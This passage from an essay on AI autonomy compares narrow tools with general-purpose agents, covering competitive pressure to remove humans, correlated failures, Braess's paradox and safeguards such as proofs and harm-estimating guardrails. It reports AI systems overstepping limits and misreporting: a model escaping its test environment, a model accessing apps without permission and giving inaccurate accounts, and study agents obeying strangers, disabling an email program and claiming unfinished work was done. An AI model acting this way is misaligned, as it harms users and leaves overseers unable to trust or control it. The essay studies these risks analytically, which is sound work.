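When the person accounts for half the time, the speedup $S$ can never exceed 2, however fast the machine becomes. A rival who removes the person doesn't have this limit. Branwen finds the Knight Capital disaster unsurprising because no high-speed trading firm could keep many people in the loop and stay profitable.

He also doubts that people remain useful for checking a system's work. In "advanced chess", where human players work with chess programs, strong players at first chose most of the moves and later picked among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and these were sometimes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

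His other reason is that taking actions makes a system learn better. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 unlabelled X-rays and a radiologist with time to label 1,000. A model that picks the 1,000 it finds hardest will usually learn more than one that gets a random selection. Branwen argues more generally that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can do whatever a tool can and can always choose not to act. He admits this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

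The economic argument is convincing about execution autonomy, and the chess and trading examples support it. But it describes pressure for machines to do the same job faster and with fewer people. A trading firm gains nothing from a router that can decide to stop trading and do something else. This is compatible with Drexler's claim that competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions. Firms could automate every step of a job and still choose the job themselves.

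General-purpose systems weaken that division of labour. A manager who can say "increase our profits" saves more time than one who has to specify each task, so competition also rewards vaguer instructions, which leave the system to decide more of what the task is. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about extinction risk from AI, adds that training models on harder problems tends to make them more driven, whatever their developers want. Its examples include a language model that got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. A narrow model could not have done this, because its outputs don't include repairing computers.

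The blog post *Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose someone asks a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, and may be the most intelligent one its owner has, so the best plan may be to let the tool act. The argument applies only if the tool can include itself in a plan. A route planner can only choose among roads, so it will never recommend giving itself more power.

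| Source | What the argument needs | What happens with a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | A flawed objective, and the means to exploit it and avoid correction | It may exploit the flaw, but usually has no action that prevents correction |
| Aguirre | Autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Generality is missing |
| Bengio and colleagues | Affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence together | It has few actions and knows about one field |
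| *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* | Competition that rewards acting without people | This holds, but the reward is for doing the same job |
| *Tools want to become agents* | A planner that can include itself in its plans | It has no representation of itself |
| Drexler | Bounded services that people can combine | Each service may be safe, but the combination needs its own assessment |

In most rows, the argument does not apply because the system lacks broad knowledge or a wide range of possible actions. A fixed task alone would not provide the same protection. If engineers gave the water controller a model of the whole economy and access to the internet but left its task unchanged, most of the arguments would start to apply.

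### Speed and authority

A narrow system can still cause enormous harm if people connect it to something dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The system only carried out its task of reporting launches. If its designers had connected it directly to the Soviet missiles, a single misclassification could have started a nuclear war. The Patriot made the same kind of error, but its authority extended only to single aircraft.

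The risk of widespread failure in electricity grids, water supplies and similar infrastructure depends heavily on how many places run the same software. Suppose 100 substations each have a controller with a 1 per cent chance of wrongly disconnecting in a severe heatwave. The expected number of failures is one, whether the controllers are different or identical. But if they fail independently, the chance of losing ten or more substations is less than one in a million. If all 100 run the same program and receive the same misleading temperature data, there is a 1 per cent chance of losing all of them at once.

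An operator who looked only at the average would see no difference between the two grids. Real controllers would fall in between, since different suppliers often copy the same methods and identical programs rarely get identical inputs. The flood of help requests from Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout was a mild case of this.

Speed makes this worse because people don't have time to learn from the first substation and disconnect the second. Branwen's argument suggests that operators will be under steady pressure to accept that speed, since a controller that waits for approval may react too late to prevent ordinary faults. Operators should therefore decide in advance which actions need approval. A machine can reroute power alone because that is easy to reverse, but shutting down a hospital's supply should wait for a person or at least a separate check.

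### Systems that interact

Harm can also come from several systems that each do their job properly. Branwen points out that route planners change the traffic they predict, because so many drivers follow them. This can lead to Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everyone's journey longer.

Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city each morning. Each of two routes has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes $n/100$ minutes when $n$ drivers use it. The northern route starts with its narrow road, and the southern route ends with its own. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes

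$$\frac{2000}{100} + 45 = 65 \text{ minutes}$$

Then a route planner starts to suggest a side street that joins the two narrow roads and takes almost no time. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, which is less than 45, so the planner correctly tells each driver to use both. Once everyone does, the trip takes $40 + 40 = 80$ minutes, 15 more than before. Any driver who goes back to an old route needs 85, so the planner is still giving all 4,000 drivers the best advice available.

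Nobody would call a slow commute a catastrophe, but automatic weapons could get into the same kind of trap. Imagine two neighbouring countries whose batteries return fire automatically. If each answers every shot with $k$ shots, then $x_0$ shots grow after $n$ exchanges to

$$x_n = x_0 k^n$$

With $k = 0.9$, an accidental volley of ten shots shrinks to between three and four after ten exchanges. With $k = 1.2$, it grows to about 62 and keeps growing. Each country could test its own battery for years without finding the problem, because the outcome depends on both batteries. Each battery would also be defending against attack, just as its owner wanted.

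Bengio and colleagues also raise the possibility that narrow systems could collude. The closest evidence comes from the simulated pricing programs, whose high prices mostly disappeared when they faced unfamiliar partners. That fits Drexler's view that collusion among AI systems is fragile. But he was writing about far more capable systems that answer questions, and collusion that is easy to disrupt in a simulation may persist in a market where the same programs interact every day.

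### People with a harmful objective

The remaining route to catastrophe is that people choose a terrible task and the system carries it out. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues showed that AI software for discovering medicines could also propose highly toxic molecules when people used it for that purpose. This required no loss of human control, so a safety review that checked only whether the software could change its own task would have passed it.

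Aguirre explains why this matters more as tools improve. Someone with bad intentions and enough money could already try to hire a team of chemists to develop a weapon. But they would have to find chemists and persuade them to do something plainly illegal, and some would refuse or call the police. A capable tool that does what it is told removes that obstacle. Some obstacles would remain, because someone still has to turn the design into a physical object, and suppliers, laboratories and the police can all interfere.

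Scientist AI has this weakness too, because removing a machine's goals doesn't remove the user's. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could ask it how to build a weapon, or turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answer.

Safeguards against misuse therefore have to focus on people. A company can check who its customers are, keep records and refuse certain requests. These measures work only while the company controls access. Once it publishes a model for anyone to download and modify, users can probably remove the built-in protections, so Aguirre wants strict limits on publishing the most powerful systems. The decision whether to publish is at least fairly simple for a narrow model, because its developers can work out its most harmful use before they release it.

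### General-purpose agents

Even the boundary of the task is hard to enforce with general-purpose agents. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company scrapped the release after its researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

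*OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) reports that the tests found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then give an inaccurate account of what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that it accessed apps without permission. The model was supposed to be much better at working without human help, so its execution autonomy seems to have grown faster than its reliability.

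Opening a forbidden app doesn't by itself show that a model has task-setting autonomy. The model may be breaking a rule about how to do its assigned task, and it has changed its task only if it opened the app to start a different one. The difference may not matter much to a user whose private files were in the app.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what can go wrong when such agents deal with many people. They set up six agents, built on language models from early 2026, and gave them e-mail accounts, chat, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual computers. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks using the agents and trying to make them fail.

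Each agent could edit any file in its workspace, including its own operating instructions. This ability is close to what ISO/IEC means by autonomy, but the agents rarely used it. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told one of them to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling software may explain part of this, but the pattern continued after an update.

Most of the trouble arose while the agents were trying to do what somebody wanted. Some obeyed strangers who had no authority over them. One had to protect a secret but had no tool to delete the e-mail that contained it, so it disabled its whole e-mail program without properly checking that the secret was gone. Others reported finishing jobs they hadn't finished.

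Shapira and colleagues put this down partly to a missing self-model. The agents could carry out subtasks, but couldn't reliably recognise when a job was beyond them or when to defer to their owner. A poor self-model makes these agents more dangerous, although having none at all helps keep the vacuum safe. The vacuum doesn't need to know when to defer because nothing it can do would require permission, whereas an agent that can delete files and write to strangers does need to know.

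### Safeguards that depend on narrowness

Many ordinary engineering precautions work well for narrow systems because they rely on assumptions so obviously true of those systems that nobody writes them down. The same precautions can fail for a general-purpose agent.

| Safeguard | Why it suits a narrow system | What goes wrong with a general agent |
|---|---|---|
| List the possible outputs and block the worst | The list is short | Text and computer code can do almost anything that the connected equipment allows |
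| Test the system throughout its operating domain | Engineers can describe the domain | Users keep finding new kinds of task |
| Put the off switch outside the system's reach | None of its outputs affects the switch | An agent that can run commands may be able to alter the software that stops it |
| Use different software at different sites | Separate designs are affordable | Many agents depend on the same few language models |
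| Limit who can set the objective | Few people have access to the settings | Instructions can arrive in any e-mail or web page |

Aguirre wants autonomous systems to come with guarantees, by which he means an estimate of how likely a failure is and a reason to believe it. Testing alone can rarely provide such a guarantee against catastrophic failure. By the rule used earlier for the acne prescriptions, a team that wants to show failures occur less than once in a million runs needs about three million runs without a failure. Engineers might manage this for a substation controller in a simulator, though the result would be only as reliable as the simulator.

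The alternative is mathematical proof. Engineers can write a short separate program that blocks the main controller from disconnecting more than three substations in an hour, and prove that it always does so. The proof holds whatever the controller has learned, so nobody has to understand its neural network. AI tools that write proofs are making this practical for longer programs. For a general agent, it is hard to know what to prove because, unlike the substation limit, "never does anything its owner would object to" isn't a precise statement.

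Bengio and colleagues suggest a guardrail that estimates harm instead of proving its absence. Before an agent acts, a separate system works out the probability of harm under each plausible explanation of the evidence and takes a weighted average:

$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_i w_i\, P_i(\text{harm})$$

Here $w_i$ is the probability that explanation $i$ is right. Suppose a pressure reading at a chemical plant has two equally likely explanations. If the sensor is faulty, opening a valve is harmless. If the reading is correct, opening it has a 20 per cent chance of causing a leak. The average risk of a leak is 10 per cent, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 per cent blocks the action. A system that relied only on the faulty-sensor explanation would open the valve.

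They add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks. This is easy to arrange at the chemical plant, where the guardrail has to deal with pressures, valves and leaks. For an agent that can write software and negotiate with people, it means building a second, about equally capable system and having good reason to trust it.
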